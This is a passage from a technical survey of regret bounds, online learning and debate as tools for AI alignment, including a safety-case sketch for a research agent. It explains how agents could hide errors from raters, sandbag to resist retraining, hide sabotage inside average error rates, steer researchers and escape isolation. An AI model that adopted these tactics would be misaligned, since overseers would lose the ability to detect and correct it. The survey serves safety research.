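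In the insulin simulation, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. None of the tests involved a language model or a human rater, so they show only that the method can find errors in a reward when the comparisons reflect the true objective.

### Raters who see only the log

Real raters often don't see everything the agent did. A coding assistant may run hundreds of commands and show the rater only a short log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when raters have to guess the rest. They write J for a policy's true expected reward and J_obs for its expected reward as raters would estimate it from what they see. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF leads to a policy that maximises J_obs.

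One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, and a failure without one −6, because it is harder for the user to repair. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it did nothing. A rater who considers these equally likely values an empty log at −3.

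| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −3 |

Training on this rater's choices produces an agent that hides errors. If regret is calculated from the rater's judgement, that agent has no regret and the honest agent has a regret of 1 per task, because both are now compared with the policy that looks best to the rater. The honest agent looks better only if the rater believes that more than five in six empty logs come from tasks with a hidden failure. A rater who knew the agent's habits would treat every empty log as a failure, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors.

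Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better because raters overestimate it more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no trace, the agent may print a long log that the user doesn't want to show that it did the work. When each outcome always produces the same log, any policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

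A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could account for those beliefs when inferring the reward. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of four cases, standard RLHF never reached the best policy, while a version given the correct beliefs reached it in three, one of which they attribute to luck. Even when the raters' beliefs are known, comparisons can leave the reward ambiguous. In the installation example, a successful run produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so no comparison can reveal whether the user minds the difference. Some rewards that fit the raters' choices perfectly still lead to high regret.

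### What the rater would want if informed

*Evaluation error* is the name that *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives to the difference J_obs − J. If Δ(π) is the evaluation error for policy π, the regret that an informed rater would calculate is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{obs}}(\hat\pi)\big] + \Delta(\hat\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*).$$

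For the agent that hides errors, compared with the honest one, this is −1 + 1.5 − 0, or 0.5 per task. A rater who overrates both policies equally does no harm, because the two errors cancel. The theorems about comparisons bound only the term in square brackets, and training can increase Δ(π̂) while reducing that term.

A developer can try to reduce evaluation error by improving the rater's judgement, for instance by having two models debate the answer. A second approach is to check a sample of judgements against fuller information. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) analyses a form of this second approach. After each action, the learner sees an easily obtained signal, such as a rater's quick verdict, and decides whether to make the extra effort to observe the true outcome, such as a review of the full log. Regret depends only on the true outcome.

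Their algorithm predicts the outcome from the quick verdict. When it checks the true outcome, it corrects the prediction by the error divided by the probability of a check, the same weighting that Exp4 applies to losses. For example, if it predicts 0.8, the truth is 0.3 and it checks one case in ten, it records 0.8 without a check and −4.2 with one. Over many such cases the records average 0.3, the true value, however misleading the quick verdict was. The algorithm is more likely to check when the policies it is comparing disagree and when the quick verdict leaves more doubt.

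With K actions, N policies and B checks in T rounds, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KT\ln N}\left(1 + \sqrt{T/B}\right).$$

With ten standard replies, 100 policies, 10,000 rounds, and constants and logarithms set to 1, this is about 1,360 if the developer checks every case, 2,820 with 1,000 checks and 7,470 with 100. Lee and Kosorok tested the method on synthetic data and video recommendations, where a check revealed the true outcome. A full log would likewise show whether an agent hid an error message. But even a reviewer who can read all of a long proof or a large program may miss the flaw, and the check then measures regret by a second judgement, which is better informed but can also be wrong.

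## Retraining a deployed model when single decisions matter little

A developer can keep training a model after release on the cases users bring to it. A mistake then lasts only until an update corrects it, which is often good enough. If a shop's refund assistant misjudges a new kind of complaint for a few days, the shop loses some money before retraining corrects the error. In 2021 Christiano used this idea to define a low-stakes setting. He argued that if a regret bound holds there, the main remaining problem is finding a good objective to train on.

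### Stakes and latency

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. To make this precise, let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if somebody makes the model give output y at decision t and the model is aligned, meaning that it does what its overseers want, at every later decision. The stakes, ρ, are the most that U_t can differ between two outputs. The latency, k, is the number of decisions made before new feedback can change the model, so the developer can train on everything up to decision t in time for decision t + k. Over T decisions, the goal is to come within order

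$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

of the total utility of an aligned model.

Suppose the refund assistant handles 1,000 requests a day, the shop retrains it every night, and a wrong decision costs at most $100. Then ρ is $100, k is about 1,000, and the assistant can lose at most ρk, or about $100,000, before retraining takes effect. Christiano considers the bound meaningful only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

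Because U_t assumes aligned behaviour afterwards, ρ measures only the harm that an aligned model couldn't undo. DAgger's recoverability constant, u, is the same idea with a human expert in place of the aligned model. If one decision could let the model seize resources or corrupt its own training, ρ would be as large as everything at stake and the bound would be useless. For irreversible decisions like these, the model should ask a mentor before acting.

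When stakes are low, developers don't need to anticipate difficult cases. If the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but the developer trains it on the new cases and little is lost. The system can still do harm, however. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. An AI could still ruin such a world if people didn't understand the steps. Retraining wouldn't help, because people would keep rewarding each step.

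Christiano likes the assumption partly because it concerns the task and not the AI. A developer can't satisfy it by declaring that the model has good intentions, or use it to excuse a training method that creates high stakes of its own, for instance by letting the model edit its training data. He concedes that the separation between task and AI is imperfect, since U_t depends on how the developer trains the model.

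### From single decisions to total regret

Christiano's argument begins by splitting the regret into single decisions. Let y_t be the deployed model's output and y*_t the output that an aligned model would give in the same situation. In expectation,

$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

The left side is the utility of aligned decisions throughout, minus the utility that the deployed model achieved. U_t(y_t) assumes an aligned decision at t + 1, so it equals U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}), and the terms in between cancel. For example, suppose three aligned decisions would give a utility of 300. If the model makes the first decision and the other two are aligned, the total is 290. If the model makes the first two, the total is still 290, and if it makes all three, the total is 270. The model's decisions lost 10, 0 and 20, which add up to the total shortfall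 of 30.

The left side is a policy regret because the aligned model runs from the start. But every term on the right concerns a situation that the deployed model reached, so the developer can train on it. DAgger's proof works the same way, moving the handover from robot to expert one step at a time.

Online gradient descent can then limit the sum. Write w_t for the model's parameters and w* for those of a fixed comparator. After each decision, the algorithm computes the gradient g_t, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a step of size η the other way. The squared distance to the comparator changes as follows:

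$$\lVert w_{t+1}-w^*\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*) + \eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2.$$

If the loss is convex, the product in the middle term is at least as large as the model's excess loss over the comparator. A decision on which the model does worse than the comparator therefore pulls it closer, apart from some overshoot in the last term. The squared distance starts at some value D² and can't fall below zero, so the model can't do worse very often. If no gradient is longer than G, summing over all decisions gives

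$$R_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}, \qquad \text{which becomes} \qquad R_T \le DG\sqrt{T} \quad \text{when } \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}.$$

*Online Strongly Convex Optimization with Unknown Delays* (2021) attributes this √T rate to Zinkevich (2003). If DG is about ρ, it is Christiano's bound with a latency of 1. Christiano allows the developer to estimate the gradient from the score of one sampled output, as long as the estimate is correct on average. Such estimates are noisy and can make G much larger than ρ, so the constant in "order ρk√T" may be large.

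### How long the bound takes to become informative

The total loss over T decisions can't exceed ρT. Constants aside, Christiano's bound is therefore informative only if k√T is less than T, that is, if T exceeds k². With k = 1,000, the bound after a million decisions equals the largest possible loss. After 100 million decisions, it still allows a loss of 10% of the maximum for that many decisions.

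If a model is retrained every k decisions, k² decisions take k rounds of retraining. The refund assistant would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, before its bound excluded anything, and about 274 years before the bound reached 10%. A busier system with the same nightly schedule would take longer. At a million decisions a day, it would need a million days before its bound excluded anything.

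Much of this comes from the form of Christiano's target. He works out only the case k = 1 and expects longer latencies to be basically the same. The factor k can arise because the model takes up to k other steps while it waits for feedback on a decision. The gradient that arrives is for parameters up to kηG away from the current ones, which adds up to about ηG²k to the regret per decision. The total is of order DGk√T with the step size above, but only of order DG√(kT) with a step size smaller by a factor of √k. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) similarly separates regret into a learning term that doesn't depend on the delay and a drift term that does.

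Running k copies of the learner and giving each one every k-th decision also achieves the smaller figure. Each copy gets its feedback before its next turn, so it has ordinary regret of order √(T/k), and the total for k copies is k times that, or √(kT). *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) lists a bound of this form from Mesterharm (2007), together with a matching lower bound. *Handling Delayed Feedback in Distributed Online Optimization* (2024) reports the same rate for gradient descent when the squared delay is at most T, so multiple copies are unnecessary in that case.

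| Latency k | Decisions before ρk√T equals the maximum loss | Decisions before ρk√T is 10% of the maximum | Decisions before ρ√(kT) is 10% of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 10^12 | 10^14 | 100 million |

At the smaller rate, the assistant reaches 10% after 100 rounds of retraining, no matter how many requests it handles per day. A developer who can use this rate has much less reason to worry about latency than Christiano's formula suggests.

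The smaller rate assumes that the learner gets a gradient for every decision. Under bandit feedback, it has to estimate the gradient from the scores of its own outputs. For convex losses and m adjustable parameters, Ryabchenko and colleagues prove a bound that, with constant latency, is of order

$$\sqrt{kT} + T^{3/4}\sqrt{m}.$$

With 100 parameters and 100 million decisions, the second term is 10 million, or 10% of the maximum. With a billion parameters, it exceeds the maximum until the number of decisions, T, reaches 10^18. To cover large models, a guarantee for scored outputs therefore has to use more structure than convexity.

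### Losses that are not convex

Neural networks break the proof's first assumption, that the loss is convex. Without convexity, a step that reduces the current loss can take the model further from the comparator. For example, if a loss has two valleys with floors of 0.2 and 0.1, gradient descent that starts in the shallower valley may never leave it, in which case its average regret never falls below 0.1.

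Christiano acknowledges that one usually can't prove much of interest about gradient descent on neural networks, but he gives three reasons for optimism. First, the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with an online bound, though he would change his mind if others weren't. Second, he argues that the failure to find the best parameters hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the comparator should be the best model that training can find. Third, a satisfactory alignment method already requires an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and the regret bound needs basically the same explanation.

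The second reply nearly makes the bound true by definition, because training that always ends in the 0.2 valley has no regret against the best model it can find. Whether that model is aligned depends on the third reply, which sets a requirement for alignment methods that don't yet exist. The empirical argument is better supported, but it concerns average performance on measurable tasks, not regret against an aligned model.

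### An aligned comparator that moves

The derivation also fixes w* for the whole run, whereas Christiano's comparator changes. At each step he compares the current model, M_t, with M*_t, an aligned model that is competitive with M_t. As training makes M_t more capable, M*_t has to become more capable too.

In his foreword to Orabona, Cesa-Bianchi points out that online learning can also use a comparator that switches between models over time. The derivation above shows what this adds. If the comparator's parameters travel a total distance P, and D now limits how far apart any two parameter settings can be, the bound becomes

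$$DG\sqrt{T\left(1 + \frac{2P}{D}\right)},$$

provided that the developer knows P and sets the step size accordingly. Take a million decisions with DG equal to ρ. For a fixed comparator, the bound is 0.1% of the maximum loss. If the comparator travels a distance of D every 1,000 decisions, it is about 4.5%, and if it does so every ten decisions, about 45%. A comparator that moves by a fixed amount at every decision makes P grow in proportion to T, and the average regret need not fall at all.

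Christiano isn't concerned about this gap because he expects similar methods to give a bound against the best transformed version of the current model. The comparator would then change as the model does, but the transformation, such as "use the same knowledge and report it honestly", would stay fixed. He would also accept a bound against the single most competent aligned model at the end of training, although he expects that to be somewhat harder. This second bound fits the standard theorem, but it compares an early model with one that has learned far more, so the refund assistant would have regret in its first week for not knowing what it learns in its third year.

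### Utilities that nobody can compute

The argument also assumes that the developer can calculate U_t(y), or at least an unbiased estimate of it. But the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will know for years. The developer could wait for them, which would increase the latency. If the effect of a refund decision on customer loyalty is clear only after a year, k rises from 1,000 to 365,000. At the smaller rate, the assistant would then need a century to reduce its bound to 10%.

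Christiano instead asks only that the model do as well as an aligned model in somebody's subjective expectation, though perhaps not on every possible sequence of events. The developer scores each output by the overseer's best estimate of its utility. This works only if the overseer knows enough to judge the output. Suppose a model asked for an original story copies one from an obscure book. An overseer who doesn't know the book may give the story a high score, and the model then has no regret by that score.

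The overseer would need to be what Christiano calls "ascription universal" in his post *Towards formalizing universality*. A question-answering system has this property if, roughly, it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Such an overseer would know about the copying whenever the model had information about it. Christiano writes that the prospects of iterated amplification and debate, two methods for supervising advanced AI, seem to depend on whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

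Without such an overseer, errors in the scores, like wrong labels, can add a loss that grows in proportion to the number of decisions and soon exceeds the regret that the theorem bounds. Christiano agrees that the main difficulty is probably the objective, and says he would work on the conceptual questions before the technical ones about regret.

### Credit from trivia

Even with exact scores, a bound on the total allows failures on important decisions. In his older essay on Arbital, Christiano describes a predictor that does as well as any human overall but may otherwise behave as badly as possible. It can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to people, and it gains a point each time it gets the detail right. Each of these points offsets one completely wrong prediction, which it makes when somebody uses it for an important decision.

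Suppose there are 10,000 trivial predictions and 100 important ones. A human guesses on the trivial ones and gets half of them wrong, but gets every important one right, for 5,000 errors in total. The predictor gets 4,900 of the trivial ones and all 100 important ones wrong. It also makes 5,000 errors, so its regret against the human is zero.

Christiano fixes this by defining the comparator class in terms of the predictor itself. The class contains every simple modification of the predictor, such as any strategy a human could carry out while consulting it, or any linear predictor that uses its output as an extra input. One such strategy follows the predictor on trivia and human judgment on the important questions. It makes 4,900 errors, so the predictor now has a regret of 100.

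This makes the failure visible but doesn't always rule it out. With 100 modifications in the class, the full-feedback bound for 10,100 predictions is about 152, so the predictor could still get all 100 important questions wrong. With a hundred times as many important and trivial questions, the bound is about 1,525, and the predictor can fail on at most about 15% of the important ones. If only the number of trivial questions grows, the bound never rules out the failure. The modification also has to be simple, so somebody must be able to recognise an important question when it arrives.

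Another difficulty is that the comparators change whenever the predictor does. A developer could combine the predictor's modifications by exponential weighting, but the result would be a new predictor with its own modifications. Christiano himself calls the approach unsatisfying.

The low-stakes bound is less vulnerable to this trick because it measures utility, and a correct guess about trivia adds too little utility to offset an important mistake. The trick works again if the training score counts all answers equally, as many measures of accuracy do.

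### Unspent regret

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, raised a different problem in an exchange with Christiano. If a model's regret is 1,000 below the proved bound, the model could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding it. For example, the full-feedback bound for a million decisions and 100 policies is about 1,517, so a model that finished training with a regret of 517 could make 1,000 more errors after deployment.

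Dai first asked whether the developer could use up most of the mistakes the regret bound allows during training, so that few remained for later. Christiano called this extremely infeasible. Nobody knows the exact bound for a real model, and the developer would have to find every mistake the model could make.

His own plan is to use the bound on average performance directly, since repetition can turn a guarantee about averages into one about the worst case. If a model could be wrong 1,000 times in a row, the developer runs it 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training effort. The model he has in mind searches for inputs on which a second model misbehaves. If the search fails 10% of the time, a tenth of the tests are wasted, but that doesn't make the second model fail on a tenth of its inputs.

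This answer suits tasks that someone can repeat and check. One right answer among 1,001 is useful only to someone who can identify it. A dangerous input, for example, is easy to recognise once the second model has misbehaved on it. A refund assistant decides each request only once, so its operator has to rely on the low-stakes assumption, which limits the loss from 1,000 wrong answers to $100,000.

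Dai then asked about models that need humans in their training. Such a model might incur the rest of the regret its bound allows at any time after deployment, when the world has changed and human feedback is very slow compared with the AI. The developers would have to either fall behind competitors or continue without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that the regret could occur then. He added that this is true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned one can get its new training data from the world.

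He was still fairly optimistic. In iterated amplification, a model breaks a hard question into easier ones with help from copies of itself. If the pieces that reach humans are simple enough, or if no human is needed in the end, the model might learn all it needs from people before the world changes. He put the chance of this above 50%, assuming that iterated amplification works. If neither condition holds, he said, it isn't clear that anything formal can be done. So Dai's problem remains for any system that depends on continued human feedback, and the loss depends on ρ and k.

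### Every update is also a deployment

Some alignment researchers argue that online learning doesn't change the risk much. At decision t, the model has trained on decisions 1 to t − 1 and faces a new case, just as it would if training had ended the day before. If training can produce a model that only appears to share its overseers' goals, then n steps of online learning are as likely to produce one as n steps of ordinary training. The online steps may be more dangerous, because they usually take place outside a sandbox. Later correction doesn't help if the model has already done something irreversible.

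Frequent updates might deter such a model from misbehaving early, because the developers would soon train the misbehaviour away, but a model that waits isn't necessarily safer. An early, recoverable failure would warn the developers, whereas one that waits may act when recovery is impossible.

The objection is weak in a low-stakes setting, because no single decision can do much harm. But it does show how easily a setting can stop being low-stakes. The bound no longer applies if a model disrupts its own training, even if it causes no global catastrophe. If the risk of that is one in 100,000 per decision, the chance that retraining still works after a million decisions is less than one in 20,000. A developer who relies on this bound therefore has to protect the retraining process from the model.

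### A better average with more violations

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) simulate a learner with low average regret that breaks some rules more often than a cruder policy. Their agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, in 144 situations that differ in how valuable the task is and how serious breaking the rule would be. People never reward the task in 60 of these situations, and in the rest they sometimes reward the task and sometimes the rule.

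Only copies of the agent that take the rewarded action reproduce, and all copies face the same reward. A population then grows fastest if its copies take each action as often as people reward it. Brennan and colleagues define growth regret as the shortfall from this best growth rate. A regret of 0.01 means the population falls behind by about 1% per generation.

The learned policy counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation and chooses actions in those proportions. The comparator is the best fixed linear policy, which weighs the value of the task against the seriousness of the violation with the same two weights in every situation. The linear policy has lower regret until each situation has arisen about nine times on average. After 20,000 generations, or about 139 occurrences of each situation, the learned policy's regret is 0.005 and the linear policy's is 0.074.

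But in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task, the learned policy breaks the rule more often than the linear policy. Where the task is least valuable and the violation most serious, the learned policy breaks it 0.69% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the linear policy. The counting rule starts at 50% in every situation, however serious the violation, and comes down only as examples accumulate. The linear policy can infer from the seriousness alone that it should almost never break the rule there.

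The learned policy is still much better on average across the 60 situations. The published weights imply that it breaks the rule about 0.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for the linear policy, whose violations are concentrated where the task is most valuable. An operator who cares equally about all violations should choose the learned policy, but one who cares mainly about the most serious and least tempting violations might not.

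The learned policy also has an online guarantee that holds for any sequence of rewards. In a situation that has arisen n times, its total logarithmic growth is within ln(n + 1) of that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For 139 occurrences, the gap is at most about 4.9, or 0.036 per occurrence. Where people never reward the task, a learner that satisfies this bound can still be expected to break the rule 4.5 times in 139 checked decisions, with only a 0.7% chance of never breaking it. That is acceptable if each violation does little harm, but not if a single violation would end the deployment.

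Brennan and colleagues repeated the exercise with small neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. A network that predicted which action people would reward, and retrained on its whole history, had a regret of 0.0011, lower than the counting rule's. The same network trained only on the newest case had a regret of 0.13, which didn't fall with experience. These results give some support to Christiano's hope for neural networks, but only for small networks in an unchanging environment with accurate feedback.

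Retraining can also undo what a model has learned. In another test, the networks entered a sandbox that rewarded only the task. After about 21 more occurrences of each situation, the network with its full history broke the rule 12% of the time in the 60 situations where people never reward the task. The networks trained only on the newest case broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four occurrences. Keeping old data protects a model against a temporary change like this one, but when people's wishes really change, it also slows the adaptation that the low-stakes argument relies on.

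## A safety case for an AI research agent trained by debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted it. An alignment safety case argues that an AI system won't cause egregious harm on its own initiative, even though it could.

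In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) apply the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The argument relies on Christiano's low-stakes bound, which needs a good training objective, and debate is meant to supply one. The safety case is only a sketch because several steps depend on research that nobody has done. They don't think a developer could make a strong case with current techniques.

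### An oracle and an offline datacentre

The company runs two copies of the model. One is an oracle that answers developers' questions and helps them plan research but can't run code. The company logs and monitors the oracle's conversations. The other copy is an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and get back something like a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks. They then reset the datacentre. The questions are technical and exclude value judgments, and the sketch assumes the model is not extremely superhuman.

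A debate evaluates every answer and every action, and the company continues to retrain the model every k steps. Developers use the finished paper only if it passes all of several further debates. The main argument covers the agent, and the oracle needs a separate argument because it could do harm by manipulating the developers.

### How debate training works

In a debate, one copy of the model defends an answer and another attacks it. They break the disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one to dispute further, and repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. The judge sees only one branch of a huge tree of arguments, but good debaters should choose the branch that matters.

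A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an obfuscated argument, one that contains an error nobody can find. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, and supports this with ten subclaims, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that a subclaim is false. But finding out which one could require factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

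*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to prevent this. A prover supplies the subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too low or too high. Suppose each subclaim says that one of the ten ranges contains no factor, and exactly one range does contain a factor. The estimator can then give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. A prover that picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it gains nothing on average.

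The proof that a suitable estimator exists uses online gradient descent, the algorithm behind Christiano's bound. The loss measures how well the prover can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, and gradient descent adjusts those probabilities until the prover can't distinguish them.

The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
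2. In any such equilibrium, at most a share ε′ of the model's outputs are wrong.
3. Retraining keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

### Whether training has reached an equilibrium

In an approximate equilibrium, neither debater could raise its average payoff by more than a small amount, α, by changing its policy. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the prover commits to a policy and the estimator responds. The prover's policy regret is therefore at most α, because the comparison includes the estimator's response to the new policy.

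Developers can check that rewards have stopped rising, but this doesn't show that the debaters have found their best strategies. Training can only reinforce strategies that a model tries. A model is exploration hacking if it deliberately avoids some high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

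Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that this can work. They trained language models to underperform on certain tasks and then tried to restore the lost performance with reinforcement learning. Some of the models resisted, and their reward curves stayed flat, much as if they had nothing left to learn. Monitor models could detect the behaviour from the outputs, and training on examples of good work quickly reversed it. The resisting models had learned to underperform through narrow training and reasoned about it openly, so a model that developed the strategy by itself might be harder to catch. Examples of good work may also be unavailable when the task is to argue better than any human.

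The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't forgoing substantial reward. One proposal is to hold the prover fixed and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, the prover probably wasn't holding back. But the estimator comes from the same model and might be holding back too. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap.

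A commenter on the online version of UK AISI's sketch argued that a complete guarantee would be almost as hard as alignment itself. It would have to ensure that the model reveals everything it knows that people could verify, even a password they could check but would never guess. The commenter thought that handling some cases at limited levels of capability was very doable. A limited guarantee might be enough for the sketch, which assumes limited capability, but someone would still have to show which strategies the guarantee covers.

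### From equilibrium to an error rate

Buhl and colleagues compare the model's answers with those of M, an imaginary procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge every branch. They can't check the answers against the truth, because the model is useful mainly where nobody knows the answer. The second claim therefore requires that debate give nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers be mostly true.

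For the first part, the sketch relied on the theorem about prover-estimator debate before the theorem was published. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims rarely change its conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion may change with probability at most sp, where s is the stability constant. Suppose an argument relies on what most studies of a drug found, and two thirds of them found that it works. A quarter of the studies that found it works would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so s is 4.

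For a debate of m rounds, the corrected theorem guarantees an error rate of at most ε′ if

$$\alpha < \frac{\varepsilon'}{5\,s^m}.$$

With s = 2, ten rounds and a target of 1%, α must be below about two millionths, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. The limit is this strict because the stakes double each round, so the answer to the original question is worth only 1/1,024. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring an average payoff this precisely would take about 250 billion debates. A flat-looking reward curve therefore can't show that training is close enough to equilibrium for the theorem to apply.

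The theorem also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim and that its arguments are stable. Each condition may fail for at most two questions in a million. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the answer, so instability makes the model less useful but doesn't cause the protocol to accept false answers.

The theorem's limit on the estimator's effort is also loose. If each claim splits into four and the unstated constants are 1, the limit is about 3 × 10^17 steps per bit of the question, while the full tree has only about 262,000 endpoints. Debate would still save human effort, because a person has to judge only one endpoint.

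Even a perfect copy of M can be wrong if its judges are. Random errors should average out during training, but debaters learn to exploit a bias that the judges share, just as an agent could learn to hide errors from raters who saw only a log. Splitting an argument into subclaims can also mislead judges. A prover could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination would catch this by requiring a debater to answer consistently across subclaims, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Some true conclusions in AI research also depend on experience that is hard to turn into a chain of arguments.

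Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a simpler form of debate at Google DeepMind. They trained a language model on hard mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. When a critic could attack each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on verified answers reached 77.3%, so debate reduced the shortfall from 4.7 percentage points to 2.6.

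This is encouraging, but the debate needed limits of up to 150 words. In early tests without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The error rate is also far higher than the safety case allows. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so every wrong answer counts as dishonest and ε′ was about 25% on these problems, although most of the errors were presumably unintentional.

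### Where the regret bound enters

Even if debate training works, the agent may meet unfamiliar cases after deployment or stop playing its best strategies. The third claim relies on retraining to correct this. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues suggest stating the overall result as a regret bound of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T,$$

where ρ, k and T are again the stakes, the latency and the number of decisions. The first term is Christiano's bound for a perfect objective. The second is the added loss because debate rewards some wrong answers. DAgger's bound has the same two-part form.

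The bound depends on the first two claims to establish ε′ and on the fourth to show that ρ is small. The exploration guarantee must also hold throughout deployment, because a model that avoids good strategies can prevent retraining from correcting it.

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so average regret can stay at ρε′ forever. The first term puts no useful limit on regret until T exceeds k², which takes a whole run if the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and the company retrains it every 100 actions. If ε′ is 0.1%, the two terms become equal only after a million runs, ignoring constants. Even at the smaller √(kT) rate, one run could lose 10% of the maximum before counting errors in the objective.

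The regret bound therefore can't establish a low error rate in each run, which depends on the agent starting deployment near equilibrium and changing slowly enough for retraining to keep up. If the agent changed suddenly, it could take 100 bad actions before the first correction. A company that fears a sudden change should keep k below the number of bad actions that could do serious harm.

### From an error rate to harm

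Buhl and colleagues write Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They don't know which errors debate would miss, so they treat every error as the worst possible, as if the agent were a competent saboteur. Under that assumption, the agent is safe if it can't make Z errors in one run.

Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and Z is 30. The expected number of errors is 10, but the risk depends on exactly what the error rate limits.

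| What the 0.1% limits | Chance of 30 or more errors in a run |
|---|---|
| The share of errors in every run | 0 |
| The chance of an error at each action, independently of the others | About 1 in 4 million |
| The average share of errors over many runs | Up to 1 in 3 |

In the last row, the agent makes 30 errors in a third of its runs and none in the rest. It averages exactly 10 errors per run, so it meets the error rate even though it sabotages a third of its papers. A saboteur would choose when to make its errors, so under the worst-case assumption the errors can't be treated as independent. If the developers can limit only the average, reducing the risk of sabotage to 1 in 1,000 runs requires an error rate of three in a million.

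The final check on the paper may reduce the risk. Suppose a single debate passes a false paper 5% of the time and a true one 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five debates in a series pass a false paper about three times in ten million and a true one 77% of the time. But if a false paper passes one debate because of a bias that the judge shows in every debate, it passes the other four too, and the chance that it passes all five stays at 5%.

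Developers would also have to find Z. The sketch leaves this to threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attack could succeed. The sketch discusses false research, malicious code in the agent's output and escape from the datacentre, but develops the argument only for false research. Z can also fall over time, because retraining may make the agent more capable and give it more harmful options.

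### Errors that add up across runs

The calculation applies to one run at a time. If errors could accumulate, an agent that made 10 in each run would reach 30 after three runs. The reset is meant to prevent this by removing anything one run leaves for the next. But it doesn't undo retraining, so the model's weights carry over. Buhl and colleagues mention that copies of one model might also follow the same plan without communicating.

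Pfau's (2025) talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* described how a model could mislead researchers even if each answer was reasonable. Over many questions, it could steer them away from a promising line of research, or prepare a codebase for later sabotage. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give a related theoretical result in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them to convey information unrelated to the question. A bound on the error rate doesn't limit this kind of influence, because none of the answers has to be wrong.

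Isolation can also fail. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had reached an outside company's systems in July. A developer therefore needs evidence that its own isolation works.

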